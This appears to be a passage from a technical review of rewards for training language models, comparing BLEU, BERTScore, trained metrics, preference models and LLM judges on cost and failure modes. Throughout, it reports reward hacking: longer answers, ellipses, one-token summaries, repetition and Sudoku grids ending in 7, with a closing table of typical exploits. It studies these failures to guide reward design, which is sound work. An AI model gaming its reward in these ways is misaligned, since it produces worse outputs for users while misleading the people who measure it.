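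With the larger preference model as the reward, the Qwen policy's answers averaged 554 tokens, compared with 686 with BLEU and 947 after one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. The 512-token limit in training may have helped to keep them short. On Llama, however, the policy trained with the preference model wrote the longest answers of the three. So policies commonly exploit preference models by writing longer answers, but they don't always do so.

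Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and preference-model policies. The first found the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. Both were co-authors, though they had no part in setting up the comparison. These figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so the second annotator preferred the preference-model policy's answer in 47.5% of pairs. The BLEU policy did better than the preference-model policy on two of three tests that checked the claims in their answers against web searches, and about equally well on the third. This could be an advantage of training on references, if the references are accurate.

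### Accurate rewards that fail in training

A preference model can predict human choices well and still be a poor reward, for the same reason that a good evaluation metric can. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, built an example with Sudoku, where a computer can check every answer. A small model received the first part of a grid and had to fill in the rest. The reward was a classifier trained on a million grids to recognize valid ones. The researchers labeled 500 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid, and made sure that no other grid in the training data ended in 7.

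The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. During reinforcement learning, the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to about 85%. Errors in one label out of 2,000 were enough to make the policy produce mostly invalid grids: fewer than 15% were valid, though the reward exceeded 0.8. A model trained only to predict the next number in the grids labeled valid, including the 500 mislabeled ones, got 74.7% right.

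Natural data can contain similar misleading patterns. Pang and colleagues trained a reward on Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had marked no error in 98.3% of the ellipses, so the reward came to favor translations containing "...". Soon more than three-quarters of the policy's translations contained one. Even with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, BLEU never exceeded 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run, the policy inserted the word "conduct" into sentences where it made no sense.

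Other failures come from outputs the labelers never saw. For summaries of several news articles, the reward came from a classifier trained to detect whether a summary was faithful to each article. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had only one or two, which is almost too short to contain a false claim.

When BLEURT was the reward for German–English translation, the average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of very long inputs became increasingly repetitive. For these inputs, highly repetitive translations had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for normal ones. BLEURT's training data contained almost no long or repetitive translations. An average over all test sentences would hide this fault, so developers should also evaluate the longest inputs separately.

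None of these rewards is a Bradley–Terry model, and the policies were small. The mechanism still applies, though, because any reward fitted to human judgments can learn accidental patterns in them. Similarity-based rewards have an advantage here because a cosine or a matching formula isn't fitted to labels, which can be wrong. But the encoder can still have accidental weaknesses from its training, such as sticky tokens and insensitivity to numbers.

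### Pushing a judge further

One experiment in the activation study by Zhao and colleagues bears on both questions. They found that one round of training on BERTScore changed almost nothing, while training on a language model's ratings gave clear gains. Like a learned preference model, the language model rewards quality directly instead of similarity, although it is prompted rather than fitted to preferences.

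In the main experiment, the reward combined a judge's ratings for gist and details with the overlap in names and numbers, and training ran for several rounds. In one setting, Qwen3-4B learned to reconstruct short texts from a Llama model's activations.

| Stage | Judge's score | Highly repetitive outputs | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.389 | 1.5% | 29 |
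| After one round | 0.472 | 10.8% | 41 |
| After four rounds | 0.624 | 36.6% | 48 |

Repetition spread even though the method never used a highly repetitive output as a preferred example. Another model read the reconstruction and answered questions about the original text. The judge graded those answers without seeing the reconstruction, so it couldn't penalize repetition. A repetitive text could score well if it contained the right facts.

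A test on summaries of patient notes, with a Llama model reading its own activations, revealed losses that the main score did not reflect. After four rounds, the score for the patient's chief complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But the patient's sex was correct only 70% of the time, down from 96% and no better than answering without any text. Accuracy on age to within two years fell from 49% to 27%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reward rarely emphasized such details. After one round of training on BERTScore alone, none of the outputs were highly repetitive, but quality did not improve.

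### Small metrics against large judges

For a narrow task, a trained metric can sometimes match a much larger general-purpose judge. Gehrmann tested COMETKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. Given two translations that were hard to tell apart, it had to pick the one people had rated higher. The table compares its accuracy with that of the two best language models on the benchmark.

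| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| COMETKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

COMETKiwi was the most accurate of the three only on English to Chinese, though it nearly tied for the lead on English to German. It was the least accurate on translations into English, trailing the other two by at least 17 points on Chinese to English. Gehrmann's conclusion that reward-model benchmarks should include specialized metrics is reasonable, but the results don't support replacing large judges in general.

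Gehrmann also tested whether models could detect whether an article supported its summary. A metric fitted to human ratings for this task correlated at 0.59 with people's judgments, while the prompted language models reached at most 0.50. Neither experiment used the scores for training, so both show only how accurate the scores are on existing texts.

### Costs and suitable uses

In tests by Chang and colleagues, the preference model with eight billion parameters took 0.039 seconds to score each output. The version of BLEU they used for training took 0.0048 seconds, about an eighth as long; the 48-fold speedup requires a faster implementation of BLEU. Scoring may not be the slowest part of training, however. Li and colleagues' training run with GRM-LLaMA-3B took ten hours longer than their other 3B runs because the policy's answers had become so long. References are cheap if a language model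 can write them. Chang and colleagues paid about $350 for four models' answers to 50,000 prompts, and one of those models was free.

| Reward | Typical exploits | Main costs | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU or ROUGE | Copied phrasing, clumsy text | References; almost no computation | A baseline for every other reward, or a check on a trained metric |
| Whole-text cosine | Padding, small contradictions, wrong numbers | References; one pass through a small encoder | Explanations and headlines, alongside a direct check of facts or final answers |
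| BERTScore | Repetition in weak outputs, generic answers | References; one pass through an encoder | Early training of a policy that writes worse than the references |
| Trained metric | Universal outputs, wrong language, a favored style | Thousands of quality ratings, usually references; a small or medium model | Tasks and languages close to those in its ratings |
| Preference model | Length, formatting, flattery | Tens of thousands of comparisons; often a model with billions of parameters | Open-ended requests without good references, with limits on length and regular human checks |
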